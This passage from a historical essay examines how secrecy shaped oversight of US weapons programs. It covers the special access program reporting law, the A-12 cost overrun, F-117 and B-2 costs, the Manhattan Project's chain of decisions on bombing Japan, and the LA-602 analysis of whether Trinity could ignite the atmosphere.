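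Collier traces how complaints from members of Congress became law. Senator John Glenn warned Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that hiding the stealth bomber's cost was weakening support for it in Congress. In 1986 Les Aspin and Bill Dickinson, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, wrote to Weinberger. They accepted that some programs had to be secret but asked for "the most basic numbers" on the bomber and a stealthy cruise missile. Weinberger gave them some of the figures.

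In December 1987 Congress added permanent rules for special access programs to the U.S. Code, as section 119 of *Title 10—Armed Forces*. Later amendments strengthened the rules, and the table describes the amended version.

| Subsection | Rule |
|---|---|
| (a) | By March 1 each year, the Secretary of Defense reports the total requested for special access programs. For each one, the report describes the program and its main milestones, its cost in every past year, its estimated total cost, and its estimated cost in the current year, the budget year and the next four years. |
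| (b) | By February 1 each year, the Secretary lists new programs, justifies their special status, estimates their total cost and identifies existing programs with similar technology or purposes. |
| (c) | The Secretary explains any plan to change a program's classification or make its secrets public at least 14 days beforehand. In exceptional circumstances the notice can be shorter. |
| (d) | The Secretary promptly reports any change in the criteria for making a program special access. |
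| (e) | The Secretary may leave information out of the reports under (a), (b) and (c) if including it would harm national security, deciding case by case. The Secretary must then give that information, and the reason for the waiver, to the chairman and senior minority member of each defense committee. |
| (f) | The Pentagon cannot start a special access program until 30 days after the committees receive notice of it. |
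| (g) | The "defense committees" are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, and the defense subcommittees of the appropriations committees. |

Subsection (f) made the biggest change. Congress added it in 1990, and it took effect in October 1991. If it had applied in 1942, congressional leaders would have heard about the atomic bomb before the Army built the plants, while refusing was still practical. The law requires only notice, not consent, but a committee with a month's warning can threaten to withhold the money.

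Subsection (e) keeps the old arrangement as an exception. Under the original definition of the defense committees, a waiver limited the information to the holders of eight posts, the same number of people who had known about stealth before the law. The current definition covers twelve.

The annual reports may have lapsed. According to a note in the U.S. Code, a later law set the reports in subsections (a) and (b) to end on December 31, 2021, but Collier, writing in August 2026, describes the reporting requirements as still in force. The end date does not apply to the rules on advance notice and waivers.

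Congress can learn from these reports only what the Secretary of Defense knows or chooses to find out, and this limit soon mattered in the A-12 program.

### The Navy's A-12

The A-12 was a stealthy attack aircraft for the Navy's carriers and was a special access program from the beginning. In January 1988, five weeks after the reporting law passed, the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a contract to develop it. The companies would share any costs above a target with the government, up to a ceiling of $4.777 billion, and pay everything beyond that themselves.

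*The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026) is a first-hand account of how the overrun came to light. Wayne Abba was a senior Pentagon analyst in an office that checked the costs of large contracts and often found problems before the armed services reported them. The A-12's classification kept the office from seeing the program's cost figures.

In December 1989 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered a review of four major aircraft programs, and on March 26, 1990, Abba's office finally gained access to the A-12's data. One of his colleagues reported that the contract was a disaster. Their chief, Gary Christle, checked the figures and concluded that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion. By March 28 the office had also estimated that the program was at least a year behind schedule, and the Navy and the two companies had not admitted either problem.

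The events of that April make it harder to blame secrecy alone. On April 4 Christle's warning reached John Betti, the Pentagon's chief buyer of weapons, and the next day an official mentioned it to Cheney. Betti telephoned the heads of both companies. General Dynamics said the excess would be at most $300 million, which it could absorb, and McDonnell Douglas said there would be none. On April 26 Cheney announced that the A-12 would continue and reassured members of Congress about the program.

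Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) reports that on May 4 the companies told the Navy's program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, that they would very probably exceed the ceiling. Elberfeld wanted to brief the Navy's top acquisition official candidly, but his superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, would not raise a problem without a solution. On May 31 the Navy ordered six more aircraft for $1.198 billion. The next day the companies formally told the Navy that the first flight would be late, they could not absorb the overrun, and the aircraft would miss some required specifications.

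Cheney refused to bail the companies out, and the Navy cancelled the contract on January 7, 1991. By then, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation*, a summary by the congressional audit office, the Navy estimated that finishing the work would cost $7.5 billion. The companies sued, and the dispute lasted until a 2014 settlement.

Secrecy obstructed the people whose job was to find such problems. Aviation Week (1990) reported that the program's performance report, which normally went to Navy headquarters, never arrived because the software that produced it ran on a computer in an uncleared building. Officials on Cheney's staff could not examine the program, and people passed on information by word of mouth instead of in writing. Navy investigators recommended fixing the oversight gaps caused by security rules.

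But people with access to the secret A-12 program did warn of its problems. A Navy cost analyst told Elberfeld twice in 1989 that the contract could run up to $200 million over its ceiling, and Elberfeld used a lower figure in his reports. That October the Pentagon's comptroller put the excess at $500 million and the delay at two years, and officials shelved the warning. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) repeats the Navy inquiry's conclusion that existing controls could have revealed the problems if people had used them properly. Overruns were also common in unclassified programs. The A-12's managers expected bad news to endanger the aircraft, and they would have expected this even if the program had not been classified.

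Secrecy probably did the most damage by weakening Christle's credibility. Betti respected Christle but trusted the Navy and the companies instead because, he told investigators, Christle was "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. Christle was new only because the program's secrecy had kept him out for two years. Abba, who admired both men, thinks Betti was treated unfairly. The Inspector General concluded that Betti should have made the Navy and the companies show what was wrong with Christle's analysis.

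### Whether secrecy made the F-117 fast and cheap

The makers of the F-117 credit special access for much of the speed of its development. A team of only six Air Force officers monitored them, and Alan Brown, Lockheed's program manager, left the contract paperwork to a colleague and had "more time to do real work". Westwick agrees that secrecy protected the engineers from auditors, Congress and conservative colleagues in their own companies.

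The stealth programs also had delays and high costs, some of them caused by secrecy. The Air Force later told a Senate subcommittee that the F-117's development costs had risen by 53 percent and that its schedule had slipped by almost a year after two test aircraft crashed. Lockheed had workers who were waiting for clearances make parts that revealed nothing secret, in a shop known as "the icebox", and Rich said the clearance problem "held us back". On the B-2, security added perhaps 15 percent to the cost and separated the designers from the workers building the aircraft. Collier reports that the program produced only 20 bombers for $44.7 billion.

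Special access status cannot explain why the F-117, the B-2 and the A-12 turned out so differently, because all three had it. The F-117 followed two test aircraft and used many parts from other planes. The A-12's builders had little experience with the advanced materials it needed, and they seemed reluctant to share technology because they were on opposing teams competing to build another fighter.

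RAND's *Application of F-117 Acquisition Strategy to Other Programs* (Smith, Shulman and Leonard, 1996) examined whether ordinary programs should copy secret ones. It concluded that the F-117's circumstances were unlikely to recur in full and that most programs should not try to recreate them. It did recommend giving program offices more authority and putting fewer performance requirements in contracts, as the F-117 program had done. Neither change requires secrecy, but both require the government to trust the program office and the contractor. Betti placed that kind of trust in the A-12's managers in April 1990, while they were withholding bad news.

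## Who made the decisions inside the Manhattan Project

The officials above Groves had few ways to check what he told them. John Betti had the same difficulty in 1990 with the managers of the A-12, a much smaller program. Franklin Roosevelt, and after him Harry Truman, had full formal authority over the atomic bomb, but Groves and his staff planned how to use it, and a few senior officials altered the plans. Historians still disagree about whether Truman made a decision at all.

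### The chain of authority

On October 9, 1941, Roosevelt told Bush to find out what a bomb would cost and limited discussion of atomic policy to himself, Vice President Henry Wallace, Stimson, Marshall, Bush and James Conant of Harvard. This Top Policy Group seldom met, and from September 1942 a smaller Military Policy Committee supervised the work. Groves, its executive officer, carried out the committee's decisions and provided most of its information.

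Two more committees began work in the spring of 1945, when the first bombs were nearly ready.

| Body | Began | Members | Part in the use of the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Policy Group | October 1941 | Roosevelt, Wallace, Stimson, Marshall, Bush, Conant | Kept policy with the president and a few advisers |
| Military Policy Committee | September 1942 | Bush, Conant, Admiral William Purnell, General Wilhelm Styer | Discussed a Japanese target in May 1943 |
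| Target Committee | April 1945 | Air force officers and project scientists, under Groves and his deputy Thomas Farrell | Selected cities |
| Interim Committee | May 1945 | Stimson, George Harrison, Bush, Conant, Karl Compton, Ralph Bard, William Clayton, James Byrnes | Recommended use without warning |

Stimson created the Interim Committee, with Truman's approval, to advise on atomic energy until Congress could set up a permanent body. Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, represented Truman on it. Four physicists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, formed its Scientific Panel. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes Groves's later explanation that Stimson wanted the committee less to get its advice than to show the world that the War Department had not decided alone. Groves had done much of the planning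 himself, so he had some reason to play down the committee's role.

The circle excluded nearly everyone in Congress, most of the State Department, and Truman. Wallace had belonged to the Top Policy Group as vice president, but nobody told Truman what Wallace had known when Truman replaced him in January 1945. For almost three months, Truman knew little more about the project than that Stimson had once asked him not to investigate a plant near Pasco, even though he would control the bomb if Roosevelt died.

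### Carrying on without a German bomb

Gosling writes that the project began because the Allies feared a German bomb, and that this fear lasted until the Alsos mission of 1944, in which an American intelligence team followed the armies into Europe to look for German nuclear research. In Strasbourg that November, the team found physicists' papers showing that Germany was far from building a bomb.

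Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project. He later recalled agreeing not to tell his colleagues why, so his departure started no argument at the laboratory. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, calls him a notable exception among people who rarely asked whether they should continue. Compartmentalization explains part of this, since few of them saw the Alsos reports, but everyone could read in the newspapers that Germany was losing. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, said with regret many years later that in the race to finish he forgot to think about why he had joined.

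The project's leaders had already been considering Japan as a target for more than a year. Byers quotes the minutes of a Military Policy Committee meeting on May 5, 1943, where the general view was that the best first target would be a concentration of Japanese warships. The committee reasoned that a bomb that failed to explode would sink in deep water, and that the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from one they recovered. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in a private note that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration".

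On March 27, 1945, according to Groves's record, the Under Secretary of War asked him whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves said he had heard no such rumors, and that stopping would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work. They agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead. Groves's concern about reputations is unusually candid evidence that the project's cost had become one reason to finish it, along with the continuing war against Japan.

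These records are evidence against the common story that the Americans simply switched targets when Germany surrendered, but they do not show that Roosevelt would have funded the project without the German threat. The threat justified starting the project. By the time it disappeared, the people in charge had other reasons to continue, which they did not have to explain to anyone who had joined because of Germany.

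### Truman's briefing

Stimson briefly mentioned the project to Truman after Truman was sworn in on April 12, 1945, and gave him the first full briefing on April 25. Groves came in by a back door to avoid reporters. Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Documents*, a collection of sources for his 2025 book, includes the papers Stimson and Groves brought. In his three pages, Stimson warned that the United States could not keep its monopoly and that the weapon might destroy modern civilization if nations failed to control it. Groves's 23 pages covered the factories, the budget, security, foreign research and the plans for using the bomb.

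The meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes. Groves recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like to read papers. Groves was relieved that Truman showed no concern about the cost. Groves presented the choice of enemy as settled, writing that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

### From a list of cities to an order

Two days later the Target Committee met for the first time, at the Pentagon. Its members wanted urban areas at least three miles across that the air force had not already burned, because the bomb would do most of its damage by blast, to lightly built houses and workshops. Tokyo was mostly rubble by then. Hiroshima was the largest untouched city not on the bomber command's priority list. The air force was destroying cities so quickly that the planners had to have some reserved, and on May 15 a directive put Hiroshima, Kyoto and Niigata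 off limits to ordinary bombing.

At its second meeting, on May 10 and 11 in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos, the Target Committee moved Kyoto to the top of its list. The members thought Kyoto's people, whom they called more highly intelligent, would better appreciate the weapon's significance. On May 28 they agreed to ignore the industrial districts, which were small and on the edges of the cities, and to aim for the center.

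*Four Days in May* (Malloy 2009) reconstructs what happened when these plans reached Stimson, who had repeatedly objected to deliberately killing civilians. On May 29 Marshall suggested to him that the first bomb should hit a purely military target, such as a large naval base, and that the Americans should warn people to leave any manufacturing area they attacked later. Neither man had seen the Target Committee's recommendations. The next morning Stimson asked Groves for them. Groves tried to put him off by saying he wanted to show Marshall the report first, but Stimson answered that on this matter he himself was "the kingpin". Stimson rejected Kyoto, which he had visited in the 1920s and knew as Japan's former capital and cultural center. Groves wrote in a note that day that Stimson and Marshall had disapproved of all three targets, Kyoto in particular.

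On May 31 the Interim Committee met with its Scientific Panel. Over lunch, some of them discussed demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese without killing anyone. Oppenheimer and Groves argued that only an attack on real buildings would impress them. Marshall, the strongest advocate of a military target, had left for other business before the committee took up targets that afternoon. Conant suggested a war plant with many workers, closely surrounded by their houses, and Stimson accepted this. Groves knew that three days earlier the Target Committee had rejected aiming at factories. According to Malloy, Groves did not correct Stimson or Conant, then or later.

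This was probably the most important moment in the decision. Stimson had the authority to insist on a different target, and he believed he had obtained a compromise. The air crews later chose aiming points that would do the most damage to the whole city. Malloy also blames the weapon's design. Los Alamos had designed it since 1944 to destroy light structures over a wide area, so by the time a senior civilian asked what it should be used on, it was suited to little besides cities.

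Secrecy kept the diplomats out of the discussion too. On May 28 Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state and a former ambassador to Japan, urged Truman to tell the Japanese that they could keep their emperor, which he thought would make surrender more likely. Truman sent him to Stimson, Marshall and the navy secretary. Stimson was sympathetic but advised waiting when they met the next day. He explained in his diary that the whole question depended on the bomb, which he could not mention in front of some of those present. Grew recorded only that there were military reasons, "not divulged". No expert on Japan attended the Interim Committee, and Oppenheimer later admitted, "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan."

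On June 1, the committee adopted Byrnes's proposal to recommend using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. When Stimson took the recommendations to Truman on June 6, he also complained about the firebombing of Japanese cities. He did not want the United States to outdo Hitler in atrocities, and he feared that the air force would leave no undamaged place to show what the new weapon could do. Truman laughed and said he understood.

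Bard, the navy undersecretary, was the only member of the committee to reverse his position. On June 27 he proposed giving Japan a preliminary warning, but his memorandum changed nothing. Groves kept trying to get Kyoto back on the target list. Stimson appealed to Truman again at the Potsdam conference on July 24, arguing that destroying Kyoto would make the Japanese too bitter to side with America against the Soviet Union, and Truman emphatically agreed.

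The written order for the first atomic attack exists partly because the air commanders apparently did not want to take responsibility for the attack without one. According to Burr's document collection, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005), Groves wrote the draft, his superiors sent it to Marshall at Potsdam, and Stimson approved it. General Thomas Handy, the acting chief of staff, signed it on July 25.

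Handy's *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* directed General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic bombers in the Pacific, to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki after about August 3, when the weather allowed. He was to drop more "as soon as made ready by the project staff". General MacArthur and Admiral Nimitz, the senior commanders in the war against Japan, received copies for their information. Truman almost certainly discussed the order but never signed it. A few days later, Stimson did ask him to approve the public statement that would announce the bombing.

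### August 6 to August 10

The Hiroshima bomb killed at least 70,000 people immediately on August 6. On August 8 Stimson described the scale of the destruction to Truman, who spoke of the terrible responsibility it placed on him. The next day another aircraft set out for Kokura, could not attack it, and bombed Nagasaki instead, killing at least 39,000 people immediately. Handy's order already covered the second bomb, so nobody had asked Truman about it.

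On August 10 Groves reported to Marshall in a memorandum that a third bomb would be ready to ship on August 12 or 13, well ahead of schedule, and ready to use after August 17 or 18. Marshall wrote on it that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan "without express authority from the President", as the Marshall Foundation's *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (2023) reports. That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. Wallace, by then secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman said wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible and that he did not like killing "all those kids".

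Truman's order reversed the arrangement of July 25, under which the bombing would continue unless he intervened. After August 10 it would resume only if he approved. This was his clearest exercise of authority over the bomb during the war. Groves later tried to take credit for the order, but he had been working to get the third bomb ready as quickly as possible.

### How the scientists' objections failed

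Bohr was the first to put the postwar problem to heads of government. In a memorandum of July 3, 1944, he argued that secrecy could not last and that only openness between nations would prevent an arms race. He wanted the Americans and British to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was finished. Churchill had already angrily rejected the idea when they met in May. Roosevelt listened sympathetically in August, but in September he and Churchill signed the private note, which rejected the proposal and called for measures to ensure that Bohr leaked nothing. When Albert Einstein suggested that scientists approach colleagues abroad themselves, Bohr refused because it would break wartime security rules.

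Two insiders, Bush and Conant, had reached similar conclusions. On September 30, 1944, they warned Stimson of a global arms race and recommended international exchange of information and inspection. Stimson took such concerns seriously, and in June 1945 the Interim Committee recommended telling Stalin about the project. Officials were therefore willing to consider an argument against secrecy, at least when it came from their own circle and did not threaten the plan to use the bomb.

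Szilard had helped start the project, and in March 1945 he wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt on the long-term dangers of the bomb. Einstein wrote Roosevelt a letter to get Szilard an appointment, but Roosevelt died before opening it. Truman's staff sent Szilard to Byrnes instead. By Szilard's account, Byrnes thought that having the bomb would make the Soviets easier to manage in Eastern Europe. Byrnes refused to pass the memorandum to Truman.

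In June a committee at the Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck and including Szilard, wrote what became known as the Franck Report. The report argued that other countries would soon be able to build atomic bombs, so American safety would depend on an international agreement to control them. Such an agreement would require trust, and a country that used the weapon first in a surprise attack would lose it. The committee therefore recommended showing the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island.

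The report was dated June 11, ten days after the Interim Committee made its recommendation. Arthur Compton had told his senior staff in Chicago that the committee existed but apparently not that it would advise immediate use. He sent the report to Stimson with a covering note claiming that it left out two important considerations, though Byers says it addressed both. Stimson's office referred the question to the Scientific Panel, on which Compton and Oppenheimer sat. On June 16 the panel answered that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

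The panel's objection was serious, because a demonstration could fail or leave Japan's leaders unmoved. But its members were judging colleagues' criticism of a plan they had already helped to make, and they had little information about Japan. Compton also seems to have made the Franck report sound more absolute than it was. American Diplomacy's *False Dissenters* (2001) argues that he started the myth that Franck's group opposed any attack on Japan, when it had also suggested how to use the bomb without making America an outcast.

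Szilard then wrote a petition asking Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed the July 3 version. He softened it to win more support, and 70 people at the laboratory signed the version dated July 17. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms, and even then to weigh his moral responsibilities.

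At Oak Ridge the petition spread quickly until military authorities stopped it, on the grounds that it implied the project had a usable weapon. Many workers there could not have signed anyway, because they did not know what they were making. At Los Alamos Edward Teller declined to circulate it. Decades later he told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it and that he was ashamed. But Wellerstein reproduces Teller's July 2 letter to Szilard, copied to Oppenheimer, in which he wrote that using the bomb in combat "might even be the best thing" because it would convince people that another war would be fatal. The letter is better evidence of what Teller thought at the time, though he may have written it partly for Oppenheimer to read.

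Groves had insisted that Szilard's petition go through official channels. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces the petition from Szilard to Compton, then to Kenneth Nichols, the district engineer, and then to Groves, who did not forward it to Stimson's office until August. Stimson's assistant marked it secret and filed it, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Groves later looked for evidence that Szilard had broken the secrecy laws and found none. Many of the less famous signers could not get clearances after the war.

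Prompt delivery of Szilard's petition probably would not have changed the outcome. The Allies published surrender terms at Potsdam on July 26, and the Japanese prime minister dismissed them. Truman could therefore have replied that he had met Szilard's main condition, although the terms did not mention the emperor or the bomb. The delay matters more because it shows how few channels the scientists had. Everyone who handled the petition worked for the program it criticized, and the scientists could not take their case to Congress or a newspaper without breaking the law.

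### What Truman decided

Truman said that he had made the decision to use the atomic bomb. In a speech he wrote for a dinner with journalists in December 1945, he wrote that he and Stimson had weighed the decision "most prayerfully" but that the president had to decide. Stimson defended the bombing in *Harper's* magazine in 1947, and the public came to see the decision as a choice between the bomb and a bloody invasion. Some of Truman's critics also think he made a decision. The historian Gar Alperovitz argues that Truman chose among several kinds of diplomacy and warfare, and thinks that a wish to impress the Soviet Union strongly influenced him.

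Malloy found no sign that any senior American official considered whether to use the bomb, as opposed to where, when and how. In a program this secret, a missing record is weaker evidence than it would be elsewhere. The minutes of a White House meeting on June 18 about invading Japan refer only to "certain other matters", which probably meant the bomb, and no surviving document records what was said. McCloy, Stimson's deputy, later recalled proposing a warning at the meeting. But it would be strange for a president to seriously weigh whether to use the bomb and leave no trace in his diary, Stimson's diary or the order itself.

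Groves described Truman's role as one of "noninterference". The historian Barton Bernstein agrees that Truman never questioned the assumption that he would use the bomb, and Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, says Truman decided not to override existing plans. Groves's later recollections are self-serving, but on this point they match papers that he and others wrote before Hiroshima. The plan to attack Japan, the design of the bomb and the preference for cities were all in place before Truman took office or within weeks of his briefing.

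Wellerstein accepts most of this but argues that Truman misunderstood the plan he allowed to continue. He made the argument first on his blog, Restricted Data, and then developed it in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025). On July 25, a day after the last conversation about Kyoto, Truman wrote in his diary that he had told Stimson to aim at "soldiers and sailors" and not women and children, and that the target would be "a purely military one". Wellerstein thinks Stimson stressed Kyoto's cultural importance so strongly that Truman believed he was choosing a military base over a city.

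Publishers Weekly's review of *The Most Awful Responsibility* notes that a sample announcement given to Truman named the "Nagasaki Naval Base" as a target, and that Stimson's notes of their meetings never record Stimson telling Truman that civilians would die. A telegram Stimson showed Truman on July 24 gave dates of about August 6 for the first bomb "of tested type" and about August 24 for the second. It left out the untested uranium bomb, so Truman could easily have expected one attack followed by a long pause.

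Bernstein and the historian Richard Frank read the diary differently. They think that Truman either failed to grasp the bomb's power or deceived himself about the target. Four days before the entry, he had heard Groves's report that the test explosion equaled at least 15,000 tons of TNT. He had also received the Interim Committee's recommendations on June 6, which included a target surrounded by workers' houses. He probably expected some civilian deaths, but he may have pictured a base with some houses near it, and nobody responsible for briefing him seems to have corrected him.

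Some of Wellerstein's evidence is weaker than it looks. His blog cites Truman's August 9 letter to Senator Richard Russell, which expresses sympathy for Japanese women and children, as a sign that Truman still believed he was hitting military targets. But Truman also wrote of "wiping out whole populations" in that letter, and Stimson had described the damage to him the day before. *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Wellerstein's later summary of the book, dates Truman's discovery of his mistake to August 8, which fits the letter better.

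Truman's August 10 order to halt the atomic bombing is the strongest evidence that he had not understood the plan, because he changed it once he knew what it had done. Japan's offer to surrender if it could keep the emperor reached Washington the same day, though, and he might have halted the bombing for that reason alone. Wallace's diary gives the killing of children as the reason. But Truman's horror did not rule out another attack. Unredacted's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017) describes a British report that he was weighing a third bomb on August 14, hours before Japan's surrender reached him.

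## Whether the Trinity test could ignite the atmosphere

Three years before the first atomic bomb was ready, the physicists working on it considered whether an explosion might start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world and kill everyone. A few of them calculated that it could not happen, and they carried on. Some members of the committees that planned the bomb's use knew about the question, but no known record shows that anyone raised it with Roosevelt or Truman.

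The AI Futures Project cites the episode as a case of a few insiders judging a risk to everyone else. The physicists were right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. It is harder to judge whether they had checked carefully enough before the test of July 16, 1945, partly because the report people usually cite as their proof dates from a year later.

### Teller's question in 1942

The worry grew out of early work on the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from *fusion*, the joining of light nuclei. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) traces the idea for the bomb to 1941, when Fermi suggested that a fission explosion could heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until it fused. In July 1942 a small group of theorists met at Berkeley under Oppenheimer to discuss fission and fusion bombs. The group included Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Hans Bethe, who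 had worked out how fusion powers the sun.

The fullest account of what happened next comes from Bethe's 1991 interview with the science journalist John Horgan, transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe recalled that Teller came into the office one day and asked what would happen to the air if an atomic bomb exploded in it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release a lot of energy when they fuse. If a bomb could ignite deuterium by heat alone, it might also ignite nitrogen, and each reaction would heat more air.

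Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to visit his superior, Arthur Compton. He took a train from Berkeley to Chicago, and Compton drove him to a vacation home on Otsego Lake in Michigan, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Nautilus dates the trip to July 1943, starting from Los Alamos, but Bethe placed it in 1942, soon after the Berkeley discussion. Compton later wrote that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life. In his memoir, he said the two men concluded that they needed further experiments to rule out the danger.

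Meanwhile, Bethe examined Teller's calculations and found assumptions he thought were unjustified. Nitrogen nuclei have seven protons each, so they repel each other strongly and can fuse only if they collide at enormous speed. He concluded that such fusion was "incredibly unlikely" in air heated by a bomb. By Bethe's account, Teller was quickly convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he got back. Bethe said in 1982 that he had not believed in the danger for a minute and would not have made Oppenheimer's trip.

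At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski. Bethe considered Konopinski's calculations much better than his own and thought they had settled the question, but he said that Compton never saw either set and so kept worrying. Oppenheimer had told Compton about the danger within weeks of Teller's question, and Bethe did not say why nobody sent Compton the answer. The 1943 limits on what Los Alamos could share with Compton's laboratory in Chicago may partly explain it.

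By the time of the Trinity test, the danger of igniting the atmosphere had become a joke. Fermi offered to take bets on whether it would happen. Bethe thought Fermi did this to relieve the tension, and that a few people may have accepted. Bethe himself was worried that the bomb would fizzle, because he had helped design the device that started its chain reaction.

The Trinity flash was so much brighter and longer than James Conant expected that for a moment he thought the atmosphere had ignited. He wrote that people had been joking about the possibility a few minutes earlier. His reaction suggests that even a member of the project's top committees knew the theorists' conclusion without knowing their reasons well enough to be sure of it.

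### What existed on paper before the test

The surviving analysis is the Los Alamos report *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin. It is dated August 14, 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Some popular accounts date it six months before the test, which makes the decision to go ahead look better documented than it was.

Earlier papers did exist. Bethe remembered that Konopinski had written "one or two very good papers" on the subject. Konopinski and Teller apparently produced an unpublished report in 1943, numbered LA-001, which survives only as a reference in other material. Oppenheimer also wrote a summary of the Berkeley meeting on August 20, 1942, which *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* cites for his remarks on hydrogen fusion. The theorists therefore probably wrote down an argument before the test, but historians cannot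 compare it with LA-602 to see how much of the later reasoning it contained.

In a letter to Fermi on October 31, 1945, Teller argued that a hydrogen bomb would be safe to test, with "not the remotest possibility" of igniting the air. He added that in his opinion the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. This is the best evidence that a participant considered the wartime argument weaker than the postwar one. However, Teller wanted the hydrogen bomb, and the comparison with Trinity made it look safer.

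LA-602 may also have been a response to outside criticism. Early in 1946 the Navy was preparing to explode an atomic bomb underwater in the Pacific. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who specialized in high pressures, wrote to Bethe to ask whether this could ignite the sea. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. He was most afraid that the public would turn against science if it learned that the safety argument had been flimsy. The laboratory forwarded his views to Groves on March 13.

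Bethe answered the question that month in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which later reprinted his article as Bethe (2020). He wrote that the nuclear reactions possible in water would fall short of sustaining themselves by an enormous factor, even at 20 million degrees. Pure deuterium would fail too at that temperature, and ordinary water contains very little of it. The alternative, heating a huge volume of water all at once, would take a bomb many powers of ten larger than anyone had contemplated. People outside the project could now examine the argument for the first time, eight months after the test it was meant to justify.

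### The calculation in LA-602

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the rate at which nuclear reactions supply energy to hot air with the rate at which the air radiates it away. The reaction can spread only if the supply exceeds the loss. They called the ratio of loss to supply the *safety factor*, so the reaction dies out if this ratio is above 1. Where they did not know a number, they deliberately chose one that made the danger look worse.

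The three physicists first estimated how much energy the reactions could supply. The likely reaction that releases the most energy turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), and releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). An electronvolt is roughly the energy that one atom releases in ordinary burning. Other nitrogen reactions release less, but the physicists assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV.

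They also needed the *cross section*, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. Nobody had measured it for nitrogen. They assumed 2 barns, or 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters, which is about the physical size of the nuclei. In effect, every pair of nuclei that touched would fuse. The energy supplied to each nitrogen nucleus is then

gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimeter of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, and ⟨σv⟩ is the average of the cross section multiplied by the speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The factor of ½ is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. With a constant cross section of 2 barns, this comes to 0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond, where T is the temperature.

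Physicists also measure such temperatures in MeV, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees Celsius. At 10 MeV, or 116 billion degrees, each nitrogen nucleus would gain about 1.3 MeV every microsecond.

They also did the calculation with a more realistic cross section, which shrinks quickly when nuclei collide too slowly to overcome their repulsion. Wiescher and Langanke note that Teller and the physicist George Gamow had used the same method in 1938 to study how stars burn.

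The fast particles from a fusion reaction collide with other nuclei and heat them. The nuclei pass some of this heat to electrons, but inefficiently, because electrons are much lighter. Electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei, and the X-rays carry the energy away because air is transparent to them. The electrons stay much cooler than the nuclei and settle at the temperature where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it. The physicists calculated that temperature and used it to find the rate of energy loss.

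At lower temperatures the loss is thousands of times larger than the gain, because few nuclei fuse. The safety factor, the ratio of loss to gain, falls as the temperature rises. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the report's abstract, which gives a lowest value of "only about 1.6" and calls the decline the only disquieting feature of the result. Air at around 10 MeV would therefore lose roughly 2.1 MeV for every 1.3 MeV it gained. An error of less than a factor of two in either rate would have been enough to reverse that result.

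### Heating enough air

The safety factor of 1.6 applies only to air that is already at about 10 MeV, and a bomb would have to heat a large volume of air to that temperature at once. The alpha particles from nitrogen fusion would travel about 57 meters through air before losing their energy. In a smaller ball of hot air, many would escape, and the ball would cool. The physicists therefore calculated what it would take to heat a sphere with a radius of 57 meters.

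Such a sphere contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, one and a half times the temperature, so the nuclei alone need 6 × 10³² MeV. The complete fission of one kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so heating the nuclei would require 1.2 million kilograms, and the electrons in the air would need still more energy. At most about 1 percent of a fission bomb's energy would heat the air in this way, which raises the requirement to more than 100 million kilograms.

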